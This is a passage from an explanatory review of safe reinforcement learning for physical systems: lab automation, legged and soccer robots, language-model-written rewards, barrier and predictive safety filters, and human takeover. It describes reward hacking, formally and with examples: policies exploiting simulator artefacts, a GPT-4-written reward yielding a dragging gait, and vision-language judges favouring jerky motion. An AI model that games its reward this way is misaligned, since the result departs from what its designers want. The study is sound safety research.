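*Safe-SDL* is a more detailed design. It would define a permitted range for every relevant quantity, simulate each operation before running it, and filter commands during execution. The filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edge. For a temperature limit of 80°C, h could be 80 − T. The filter then changes a command as little as possible while ensuring that

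dh/dt ≥ −γh.

With γ = 0.1 per minute, the mixture may warm by at most 2°C per minute at 60°C, and by 0.5°C per minute at 75°C. The guarantee assumes a correct model of the heating and enough cooling power to obey the rule. For a new reaction, the heat release may be unmeasured, and *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative limits until someone measures it.

There is little evidence for the complete design. In one example, a planner tries to add all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicts a spike of 300°C, the safety software rejects the command, and the planner switches to adding the catalyst over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention, but does not name the reaction or give measurements from the vessel. Its argument for a separate safety layer relies largely on tests in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards, but an RL policy that picks from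 a fixed set of options has different weaknesses.

*SafeLab*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested policies for handling laboratory equipment rather than for choosing reactions. Its simulator contains 64 tasks, such as pouring liquids, operating instruments and moving glassware. A run counts as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without a violation, such as a spill or too much force. For five existing policies, the safe success rate was more than 30 percentage points below the ordinary success rate in each of three areas of work. A reward based only on the final result would not have reflected that difference.

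The team then kept the existing policies fixed and used RL to train small, bounded corrections to their actions. In simulation, this raised the rate of safe success by 33 to 43 percentage points.

To check the simulator, the team replayed 50 recorded action sequences on a physical robot. The simulated and real safety outcomes agreed in 43 of the 50 cases (86%), but with so few replays the true rate could plausibly lie between about 74% and 93%. The agreement rate also does not separate false alarms from missed hazards, and only missed hazards would let a dangerous policy through. The robot repeated fixed actions without reacting to what happened, so the replays tested the accuracy of the simulator's safety predictions, not whether the corrected policies were safe on real equipment.

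Other tested systems monitor the room. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses cameras and a vision-language model to look for fires, missing protective equipment and injured workers. On data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, it scored 88% at spotting possible hazards and 95% at deciding what to do. This makes it useful as an extra alarm, but not as a replacement for a safety trip that must work every time.

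### The accident record

No published account appears to describe an RL policy causing an accident or near miss in a chemistry laboratory. *Safe-SDL* lists overheating, robot collisions, mistaken materials and containment breaches among past incidents in automated laboratories, but does not identify the individual events or say whether any involved RL. Errors in human-written scripts caused the broken doors at the Hein Lab.

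The absence of RL accidents is weak evidence of safety, because few laboratories use RL, those that do use tiny quantities, and near misses often go unreported even in laboratories run by people. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* describes a university explosion that followed several warnings. The day before, sparks had occurred in ungrounded metal equipment, including a pressure vessel, and nobody investigated. Such sparks need not affect the yield, so a policy given only the yield would also have continued. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* proposes that studies of automated laboratories report the error rate of each step, how the system failed and whether it recovered.

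## Football-playing and walking robots trained in simulation

Simulators for legged robots are much better than those for chemistry laboratories, so nearly all of the trial and error can happen on a computer. But a simulated robot never strips a gear or burns out a motor, so the policy may learn movements that would break the real robot unless the reward or constraints account for such damage. Two projects added protective terms to the reward. Engineers wrote these terms for a small humanoid footballer in one project, and a language model wrote them for a four-legged robot and a robotic hand in the other.

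### Scoring goals without breaking knees

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained to play one-against-one football on the Robotis OP3, a humanoid 51 cm tall with 20 motorised joints. The policy chooses a target angle for each joint 40 times a second. First, one policy learned to get up from the ground and another learned to score against an opponent that falls over and stays down. A second stage merged these skills into a single policy, which then played against earlier copies of itself. The three training runs covered about two and a half years of simulated time and took ten days in total.

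The table lists the reward terms for the second stage. Torque, the twisting force at a joint, is in newton-metres (N·m).

| Term | Reward | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a goal | +1,000 | Play |
| Conceding a goal | −1,000 | Play |
| Speed towards the ball | +0.05 per m/s | Play |
| Forward speed | +0.1 per m/s | Play |
| Interfering with an opponent within 1 m | Up to −1 | Play |
| Being on the ground, out of bounds or in the penalty area | −0.5 per step | Play and robot |
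| Keeping the torso upright | Up to +0.02 per step | Robot |
| Knee torque | −0.01 per N·m | Robot |

The last two terms came from experience with real robots. Energetic gaits and kicks stressed the knees enough to break gears, so the team penalised torque peaks above 5 N·m. The policies also leaned forward as they walked, which made them faster but often toppled the real robot. The team therefore gave the full upright reward only when the torso tilted by less than 11.5°. Haarnoja and colleagues report that the resulting policies rarely broke knee gears, but do not say how many gears broke before or after the change.

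With these weights, the penalty can change how the robot walks but can hardly affect whether it shoots. Walking at 0.5 m/s adds 0.05 to the reward per step, which 5 N·m of penalised torque cancels. A goal 2.5 seconds ahead is worth about 366 after discounting, so a kick that raises the chance of scoring by one percentage point adds about 3.7 to the expected return, enough to offset 366 N·m of penalised torque summed over the steps. The penalty probably worked by favouring the gentler movement when two were about equally likely to lead to a goal.

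Other protections did not depend on the weights. The team limited the range of each joint to make collisions between the robot's limbs less likely. A filter mixed 20% of each new command with 80% of the filter's previous output. If the policy reverses its command at every step, only a ninth of the swing passes through the filter. The team also fitted bumpers to the torso and replaced the hook-shaped forearms, which had snagged on the robot's cables.

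### Random pushes and results on the pitch

Domain randomisation varied the floor's friction, the joint angles by up to 2.9°, the position of the motion sensor, and the measurement delay from 10 to 50 ms. It also added up to 0.5 kg at a random point on the torso. The team kept this list short because too much variation can make a policy overcautious. The simulator also gave the torso a brief push every one to three seconds. Policies trained without randomisation and pushes fell every one or two steps on the real robot and could not score.

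The full policy transferred zero-shot. The team compared it with the robot's scripted movements, after tuning the scripts for walking and turning.

| Movement | Scripted, real robot | Policy, simulation | Policy, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (m/s) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Turning (rad/s) | 0.71 | 3.19 | 2.85 |
| Getting up (s) | 2.52 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Kicking from a standing start (m/s) | 2.07 | 2.12 | 2.02 |

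The turning figures exclude the 3 of 13 trials in which the policy fell, which the team repeated. The script stayed upright in all ten of its trials. In another test, the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds. It succeeded in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The real robots still wore out. Their hip joints came loose and their joint sensors lost calibration, so performance fell quickly without regular maintenance. The torque penalty covered only the knees, where the team had seen gears break. The policy was also so sensitive to battery charge that the robots could play for only five to ten minutes at a time.

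### Why simulated movements are jerky

Many simulators model motors as able to produce any torque instantly. According to Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, policies then learn to rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors cannot follow, and the robot vibrates. In simulation, a policy can keep the robot balanced with violent corrections many times a second without penalty. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of RL to exploit rapid signals for higher reward. It also notes that filtering the actions, as on the OP3, slows the robot's response to a push.

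Most teams therefore add penalties to the reward, usually for action changes, torque or energy.

An action-change penalty subtracts the squared difference between successive commands from the reward. Moving a joint's target by 0.5 radians in one step reduces the reward by 0.25, while moving it in five steps of 0.1 radians reduces the reward by 0.05 in total, so the policy learns to spread movements out. This penalty does not discourage a deep crouch that strains the motors continuously. A penalty on squared torque does, but it is very small for a light, rapid tremor.

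*Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) includes an energy penalty, torque multiplied by joint speed, among several penalties meant to prevent damage on rough ground. This penalty discourages fast movement under load, but it is zero when a joint holds a heavy load without moving, even though the motor heats up.

### When standing still scores best

All three penalties are lowest when the robot hardly moves. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used a human-written reward for comparison that shows how this can go wrong. The reward was for training the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to run at 2 m/s. At each step, the robot receives up to 0.02 for matching the target speed and up to 0.01 for matching the target turning rate, and loses 0.000002 times the sum of its squared joint torques.

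For example, this sum might be 2,000 when the robot runs and 300 when it stands, ignoring the smaller terms. A robot told to run straight ahead matches its commanded turning rate of zero by standing still.

| Torque penalty | Running at 2 m/s | Standing still | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.030 − 0.004 = 0.026 | 0.010 − 0.0006 = 0.0094 | Running |
| 5 times larger | 0.030 − 0.020 = 0.010 | 0.010 − 0.003 = 0.007 | Running |
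| 10 times larger | 0.030 − 0.040 = −0.010 | 0.010 − 0.006 = 0.004 | Standing |

The best choice switches when the penalty is about six times its original size. Walking slowly is no compromise, because the speed reward is

0.02 × e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25),

where v is the speed in m/s. At 1 m/s it pays only 0.0004. A robot that is learning to walk therefore earns almost nothing for its first slow steps. This probably explains why Ma and colleagues found that policies made little progress with this reward unless training began with lower target speeds.

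Robots have also stood still for reasons other than large penalties. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained football policies without first training the two skills separately, the policies learned to get up but then stood still, despite rewards for walking forward and towards the ball. They attribute this to the difficulty of discovering both skills at once. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot trained with only an exponential speed reward moved too cautiously to cross difficult terrain.

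Designers have several ways to encourage a robot to move gently without discouraging it from moving at all. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) starts its penalties at zero and raises them during training, so that the robot can learn to walk before it learns to walk gently. *Agile But Safe* (2024) penalises a robot that stalls away from its goal while facing the wrong way. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewards the robot for reaching a place by the end of the run instead of for matching a speed at every step, so the robot can choose a gentler way to get there.

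*Shape Your Body* (2026) instead stops the sum of its speed rewards and penalties from falling below zero. This helps against the early-termination trap but would not fix the example above, because with the tenfold penalty, running would score 0 and standing would still score 0.004.

### A language model writes the reward

Balancing these terms takes skilled work, and DrEureka hands much of it to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The procedure has three stages:

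1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, a safety instruction and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions. The program trains a policy with each one and scores it with a fixed measure of success. GPT-4 then gets the scores and training statistics for the best reward and writes improved versions.
2. The program tests the best policy in simulators with one physical parameter changed at a time. For each parameter, it records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
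3. GPT-4 receives these ranges and chooses which parameters to randomise, and how widely. It does this 16 times. The program trains policies with each set, and the team tests them on the robot.

In the second stage, for example, the policy worked at friction values from 0 to 10, and one of GPT-4's sets used a range of 0.5 to 5.

The reward that GPT-4 wrote for the Go1 multiplies five terms between 0 and 1. They measure speed, torso height, posture, whether every joint is within its limits, and smoothness. If any joint exceeds its limits, the reward for that step is zero. Multiplying the terms also discourages standing still. A robot that stands still but does perfectly on the other terms scores e^(−2), or 0.135, because its speed is off by 2 m/s. A robot running at the right speed and posture would score that low only if its commands were extremely jerky. The reward contains no torque or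 energy term, so it limits strain on the motors only indirectly.

### Removing the safety instruction

Ma and colleagues then asked for a reward without the safety instruction. To isolate the instruction's effect, they compared policies trained without domain randomisation. In simulation, the policy trained without the instruction ran at 1.83 m/s and the policy trained with it ran at 1.70 m/s. On the real robot, the policy trained with the instruction averaged 1.21 m/s. With the other policy, the robot fell face-first at the starting line.

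In simulation, the failed policy had dragged three feet and a hip along the ground. Its reward penalised abrupt actions and body rotation but had no term for torso height or posture. The search that selected this reward had the same specification failure. It measured success only by speed, so the dragging gait scored higher.

The safety instruction specified a torso height of 0.34 m, an upright body, smooth leg movements and joints within their limits. GPT-4 turned these requirements into a formula, but people supplied most of the knowledge about what a safe gait looks like. For a later task, the prompt also included a suggested scale for any torque penalty.

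### The comparison with human-written settings

The team measured the Go1's speed and distance on a 5-metre track. In the table, "tested ranges" are the ranges from the second stage of DrEureka.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |
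| GPT-4 | GPT-4, without tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |

With the same human-written randomisation, the two rewards gave almost the same speed. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4's randomisation, which worked only when GPT-4 had the tested ranges. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the team counted them as zero, and many immediately tripped the robot's motor power protection. An interlock was therefore still necessary, even with a reward designed for safety.

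The average of the 16 policies is fairer to compare with the human settings than the best policy, because the team could identify the best only by running all 16 on the robot. This comparison still favours DrEureka somewhat, because its policies trained only for 2 m/s, while the human-designed policy had to learn a range of speeds.

In the second task, a robotic hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The best DrEureka policy turned it 9.39 radians, and the human-designed policy turned it 3.24. But the human-written reward stops rising at 0.25 radians per second, or 5 radians in 20 seconds, while GPT-4's keeps rising above that speed. Unlike GPT-4's, the human-written reward also penalises torque and mechanical work. The average DrEureka policy turned the cube 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

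Ma and colleagues also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no existing reward function for comparison. In the laboratory, with a person holding a horizontal leash, the robot stayed on the ball for 15 seconds on average. Outdoors, it once stayed on for more than four minutes. The simulator treated the soft ball as rigid, so these results are good evidence that randomisation can compensate for some missing physics.

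### Keeping a limit on the real robot

A policy that meets a safety limit in simulation may break it on hardware. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a remote-controlled race car and a Go1, using policies trained to keep an expected cost, averaged over many randomised simulators, below a limit. With ordinary domain randomisation, the policies met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots.

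Their solution adds a penalty to the cost when the simulators disagree:

training cost = c + λv,

where c is the original cost, v measures how much the simulators' predictions of the next state vary, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If most simulators predict a stable step but a few predict a stumble, that step uses up more of the permitted cost. The policies trained this way met the limit on both machines, in five trials per policy with the car and ten with the Go1. The car also performed its task better, because the ordinary policy drove too fast and overshot its target.

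On DIII-D, Sonker and colleagues found that penalising disagreement between models seemed to make policies too cautious. By contrast, As and colleagues add the penalty to the cost instead of subtracting it from the reward, so it has little effect when the policy's cost is well below its limit. Their proof of safety requires the penalty to be at least as large as the effect of the simulators' errors. An error shared by all the simulators would not be penalised, which is also true of the DIII-D models. The limit also applies only to the average cost.

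In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) replaced smoothness penalties with limits in physical units. They used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose legs have to react quickly while its arms stay steady.

| Quantity | Limit for arms | Limit for legs and waist |
|---|---|---|
| Change in action (rad/s) | 5 | 20 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 20 | 600 |
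| Torque (N·m) | 4 | 20 |
| Joint speed (rad/s) | 1.5 | 10 |

The method builds on that of Chane-Sane and colleagues, in which a larger violation makes termination more likely. In this version, the chance of termination starts to rise at 70% of a limit. An arm joint at 85% of its limit is treated as having a 37.5% chance of ending the run at that step, so the policy learns to keep its distance from the limit. On the real G1, the arms' actions changed 2.5 times less than with smoothness rewards, and the arms' acceleration was 2.18 times lower. One set of limits worked on five kinds of terrain.

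The simulated tests suggest that separating arms from legs mattered more than using limits. Average upper-body acceleration was 7.32 with smoothness rewards and 7.19 with the original method of Chane-Sane and colleagues. It fell to 4.00 with the new method even without the early warning, and to 3.80 with it. The limits apply only during training, not on the real robot.

Shin and colleagues scale the policy network's weights so that a small change in the measurements can cause only a proportionally small change in the action. On a 100 kg humanoid, this reduced vibration about as well as an earlier method and needed less computer memory. The scaling limits how sharply the policy reacts, but not how much torque it can command.

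Constraints can also stay active after training. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed a conventional controller between the policy and a six-legged robot. The controller applies strict and flexible limits to avoid problems such as joint collisions, excessive torque and slipping feet. The robot walked on snow-covered slopes and stairs.

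### Automated rewards for humanoids

Later systems give the reward writer more information. *E-SDS* (Yalcin, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to write rewards for the G1 from example videos and terrain data. Only these rewards produced a policy that could walk down stairs, and designing them took less than two hours instead of days.

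A reward written by a language model can also have the standing-still problem. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports a humanoid walking reward, written by Anthropic's language model Claude, that gives up to 2.3 units per step for good posture, heading and height. Forward speed v adds at most 3.5 tanh(v), and less if the robot leans or turns. A first attempt at 0.2 m/s adds at most 0.69, while a fall that ends the run subtracts 8. If the attempt raises the chance of such a fall by more than about 9 percentage points, standing still earns more, even before counting the posture reward the robot would lose by falling. The paper suggests this design may weaken the signal a policy needs to discover walking.

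A model used to judge finished movements can favour jerky ones. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) showed four vision-language models clips of simulated humanoids and asked them to rate the gait. All four tended to score jerkier movement higher, with an average correlation of 0.66 between jerkiness and score. Fu and colleagues think the models mistake large limb movements for confidence. Human judges have also been misled, by a simulated gripper that only seemed to grasp its target.

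The system keeps the reward from the vision-language model separate from penalties that the program calculates from the simulated joints and adjusts during training. In one long run, joint acceleration was 59.5% lower than with an earlier method. Across three new runs, the reduction was only 7.2%, which could be due to chance. The improvement also did not carry over to another simulator or to the G1. One likely reason is the length of the simulator's time step. Changing it altered the measured joint acceleration almost fivefold, so a penalty that is mild in one simulator may be large enough in another to keep the robot from moving.

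## Robots that learn on the hardware behind a safety filter

The football and walking robots did nearly all of their trial and error in simulation. Learning in simulation is harder for tasks such as threading a flexible belt over two pulleys, where the result depends on small details of contact. A robot can learn such tasks on the real equipment if a formula, a forecast or a person keeps it within its limits. All three change some of the robot's actions, which also affects what the policy learns.

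### Slowing down near a limit

The *Safe-SDL* proposal for chemistry laboratories limits how fast a barrier function h may fall, where h is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edge. The same rule works for robots. For a robot that follows velocity commands, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, write it as

∇h · v ≥ −αh,

where v is the velocity, ∇h · v is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the designers choose. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit it may not fall at all. If the policy's command breaks this condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that meets it.

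Suppose a cart must stay behind a line 10 cm in front of a wall, and h is its distance from the line. At h = 0.40 m the policy commands 1.5 m/s towards the wall. With α = 2 per second, h may fall by at most 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 m/s, so the filter reduces the command to 0.80 m/s. After 0.05 s the cart has moved 4 cm, h is 0.36 m and the top speed is 0.72 m/s. Every step leaves at least 90% of the remaining distance, because

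h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h = 0.9h,

where Δt is the length of a step. The cart therefore gets closer to the line without crossing it. This works only if the steps are short. With steps of 0.6 s, the cart would travel 48 cm at the permitted 0.80 m/s and cross the line before the next check.

The example also assumes that the cart can change speed instantly. At h = 1.0 m the rule allows 2 m/s, but a cart that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from that speed, so the barrier has to account for what the actuators can do. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a two-wheeled Segway robot that had to stay within 15° of upright, with motors limited to 15 volts. The robot could be within the tilt limit but falling too fast for its motors to catch it, so the voltage limit helped determine the barrier. When someone kicked the real robot, it stayed upright with the filter on and fell over without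 it.

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, used a looser version to tune the cooling and heating system of a battery-electric vehicle on a test bench. Their learner takes smaller exploratory steps near the limit, with a step size proportional to 1/B, where

B = −(1/ζ) · ln(γh / (1 + γh))

and ζ and γ are tuning constants. It reached within 2% of the best possible efficiency. But the steps shrink slowly. With γ = 1, reducing h from 1 to 0.01 cuts the step to 15% of its earlier size, although only 1% of the distance remains. The formula alone therefore doesn't prevent a step across the limit, and safety depends on the tuning.

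### Checking that there is a way back

A predictive filter can check a proposed action without a formula for h. It simulates the action, then searches for later actions that would bring the machine to a state where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. If the search succeeds, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest change to the action that would make the search succeed. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) argues that this method allows nearly every safe action.

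Suppose the cart is 1.0 m from the line, moves at 1.2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². The policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² for 0.1 s. The cart would then be moving at 1.3 m/s with 0.875 m left and would need 0.845 m to stop, so the filter allows it. If the policy proposes the same acceleration again, the cart would reach 1.4 m/s with 0.74 m left and would need 0.98 m to stop, so the filter rejects it. The closest acceptable action is to brake at about 0.76 m/s².

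The search may also fail to find a plan in time. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) solves this by keeping the last successful plan. The machine carries out the rest of that plan and then switches to the backup controller, unless a later search succeeds first.

Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, do the search before training, because it can be too slow for machines that need many commands per second. They call a state unsafe if it is past a "point of no return", where no later action can prevent a violation. At 1.4 m/s, the cart would have passed this point while still 74 cm from the line. Their program computes the set of safe actions for each state, and the filter moves any other action into that set.

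Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on a physical laboratory rig with one degree of freedom, and report that the policy explored successfully and settled on a stable solution. A rig this simple is a favourable case because a table with 100 values each for position, speed and action has only a million entries. Each added variable multiplies that number by 100, and the original SafeOpt had the same problem with its grid.

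In a companion paper, *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber (2026) instead penalised the policy during training for violations that a physics model predicted. This substantially reduced violations on a simulated helicopter, but a penalty cannot rule them out.

### What a filter does to learning

When the filter changes the cart's command from 1.5 to 0.80 m/s, the training program has to record one of the two. If it records 1.5 m/s, driving fast at the wall looks harmless in the data. If it records 0.80 m/s, algorithms such as PPO compute incorrect updates, because their calculations require actions that came from the current policy. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that the program must record the proposed action for these algorithms. The policy then learns to control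 the robot and the filter as a single system. For algorithms that can learn from another controller's data, the program may record the corrected action instead.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not worsen the best achievable policy, but the policy may come to rely on the filter. Yang and colleagues measured this reliance on a simulated robot that had to cross a room without hitting obstacles, using 1,000 random layouts. They also trained some of the policies with a safety reward, which penalises commands that break the barrier condition and commands that the filter has to change.

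| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse, once the filter was removed, than a policy trained without protection. It had rarely experienced the results of its own bad commands. The safety reward fixed most of this problem. Training with both the filter and the safety reward raised success by only 0.8 percentage points over the safety reward alone, which could be due to chance. The gap grew to 4.1 points when the robot's motion was randomly disturbed, so training with the filter probably helped there.

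Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested similar remedies with a predictive filter on a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone. The drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits, so the reward encouraged it to break them. The team filtered the actions during training and subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. They started each run only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. With all three changes, 0.22% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 82.8% in ordinary training and 67.0% with the most effective fixed penalty for violations. Each step took five times as long to compute, but the policy needed only about 40% as many steps to reach a good score.

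When the team removed the filter, every policy broke the limits, so they advise keeping it on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter during and after training, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training term that pulls the policy's proposals towards the filter's corrections.

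The team also tested simulation-trained policies on a real Crazyflie, flying each policy five times with the filter on. Training with the filter raised the score by up to 20% over ordinary training, compared with up to 7.3% in the simulated tests. But it raised the score by at most 1.5% over ordinary training with a penalty for violations. If the filter will be on anyway, a simple penalty may provide most of the performance gain. The filter's main advantage in training is preventing violations, which matters most when training on hardware.

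Yang and colleagues instead used the filter only while training in simulation, then ran the policy without it on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, because the robot's noisy estimates of its own state make a filter harder to use. The robot walked around obstacles even when told to walk into them, and climbed 30 cm steps on which a policy trained without the filter and safety reward stumbled. This shows that a policy can still behave safely after the filter is removed, but nothing then corrects the robot if the policy makes a mistake.

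A filter can also be too restrictive. *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning from MPC Guidance to Learned Regulators* reports that predictive filters kept teams of robots free of collisions during training, but that fixed filters often limit learning. It proposes a second learned program that adjusts the filter's settings during operation. This could allow more exploration, but the robots' protection would then depend partly on a learned program.

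### When a person takes over

HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, lets a person stop a robot arm's bad attempt and demonstrate a better one, then uses these corrections as training data. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained the system on real arms, with camera images as input and ten policy actions per second.

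An operator first steers the robot to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. These images train a classifier to recognise a completed task. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. During RL training, the operator watches and can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse, intervening often at first and less as the policy improves.

The program keeps two stores of data and takes half of every training batch from each. Demonstrations go into the first store and the policy's own actions into the second, while corrections go into both. If the first store holds 2,000 steps and the second 30,000, the program uses each demonstration step 15 times as often as one of the policy's own. But the policy still learns from the reward, so it can find faster ways to do the task than the operator's.

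The table compares HIL-SERL with policies trained to imitate people. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

| Task | Training (hours) | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Insert a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a part to a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |
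| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

For the first five tasks, the imitation policies had the same number of training runs and a similar amount of correction. Corrections were impractical in the last two, so those imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations. The results are strong, although a policy that fails 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score in 100 trials. Starting positions varied by at most a few centimetres, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in less orderly surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this family of methods for not explicitly addressing changes in what the cameras see.

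The corrections mattered most for precise work. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object.

For most tasks, the reward was 1 when the classifier judged the task complete and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper. A person judged the Jenga attempts. The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate. If a classifier mistakes a half-inserted card for a fully inserted one, the policy can learn to stop there, so the team collected extra examples of such errors when necessary. The computer started up after the team ran the motherboard policies in sequence, which is a check that doesn't depend on the classifier.

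Human help can also distort what the robot learns. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, because the critic then overestimates future reward. This probably happens because the critic assigns a high value to the robot's bad position, even though only the person could succeed from there. By the end of training, the operators no longer needed to intervene.

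People react too slowly to prevent every hard collision, so in most tasks a conventional controller running 1,000 times a second also limits the arm's force. It pulls the arm towards its target like a damped spring. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, for example, a target 10 cm inside a circuit board would produce a spring force of 200 N when the arm met the surface. Keeping the target within 1 cm of the arm limits the spring force to 20 N, and the controller limits the damping force too. In these tasks, the controller limits the damage from bad actions and the operator mainly speeds up learning.

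### When the assumptions fail

| Protection | Model | Sensors | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Predicts how each action changes h | Measure h accurately and without much delay | Can always deliver an action that meets the condition |
| Predictive filter | Errors stay within a known bound | Measure the full state well enough to start the forecast | Can carry out the backup plan |
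| Human takeover | The operator foresees the danger | The operator can see it developing | Respond to the operator in time |

The human takeover has no formal guarantee. The two filters also need a safe starting state, as SafeOpt does, and tests can violate this condition without anyone noticing. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that about a third of two-dimensional runs and two thirds of three-dimensional runs started outside the angle limit under the default settings of a popular drone benchmark. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a filter checked a short forecast of a vehicle's motion. When the vehicle started up to 4.2 m off its path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every violation.

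The Crazyflie flights did not strictly satisfy the assumption about the model. The largest difference between the predicted and measured motion was 0.1267, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues treated the worst cases as outliers and set the bound at 0.0515. They also let the filter exceed limits with a penalty, because otherwise it sometimes found no solution. These choices made the flights possible, but the strict guarantee no longer applied. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual physics models with learned ones. This makes filters easier to apply to complex machines, but it is again unclear how large the errors can be.

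A sensor error shifts the limit that the filter enforces. If the cart's sensor overestimates its distance from the wall by 5 cm, the filter lets the cart go up to 5 cm past the line. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) adds a margin to the filter to cover errors up to a known maximum. The team ran this version on a real Segway, assuming that its camera-based position estimate could be wrong by up to 0.4 m.

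A safety filter can also fail when it updates too slowly or its commands arrive late. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) simulated a Segway with an ordinary barrier filter. The Segway stayed within its limits at 40 updates per second but exceeded them at 20, or when commands arrived 30 milliseconds late. A filter that depends on timely software therefore does not replace a safety-rated stop.

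The clearest documented failure on hardware comes from *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). A small drone flew under a learning controller, with a safety controller ready to take over near the limits of the permitted region. About 45 seconds in, the team switched on a fan that the model did not account for, and the drone hit the ground repeatedly. The team then repeated the test with a program that compared the drone's motion with the model's predictions. The program quickly detected the mismatch near the floor, and the safety controller kept the drone out of that region. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) calls this response fast but overly conservative, because it shrank the permitted region instead of recalculating it for the new wind.

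## How written objectives have failed

A safety filter enforces only the limits its designers wrote and does not check whether the reward describes the result they want. Written objectives have failed on laboratory equipment, in simulators and in games, for similar reasons.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards. The proxy is the reward that the designers wrote, and the true reward would measure everything they want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

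J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the written score and makes the result worse.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. The designers reward the robot only for cleaning the attic. A policy that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 but is worth 2 to the owner. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, so training favours it.

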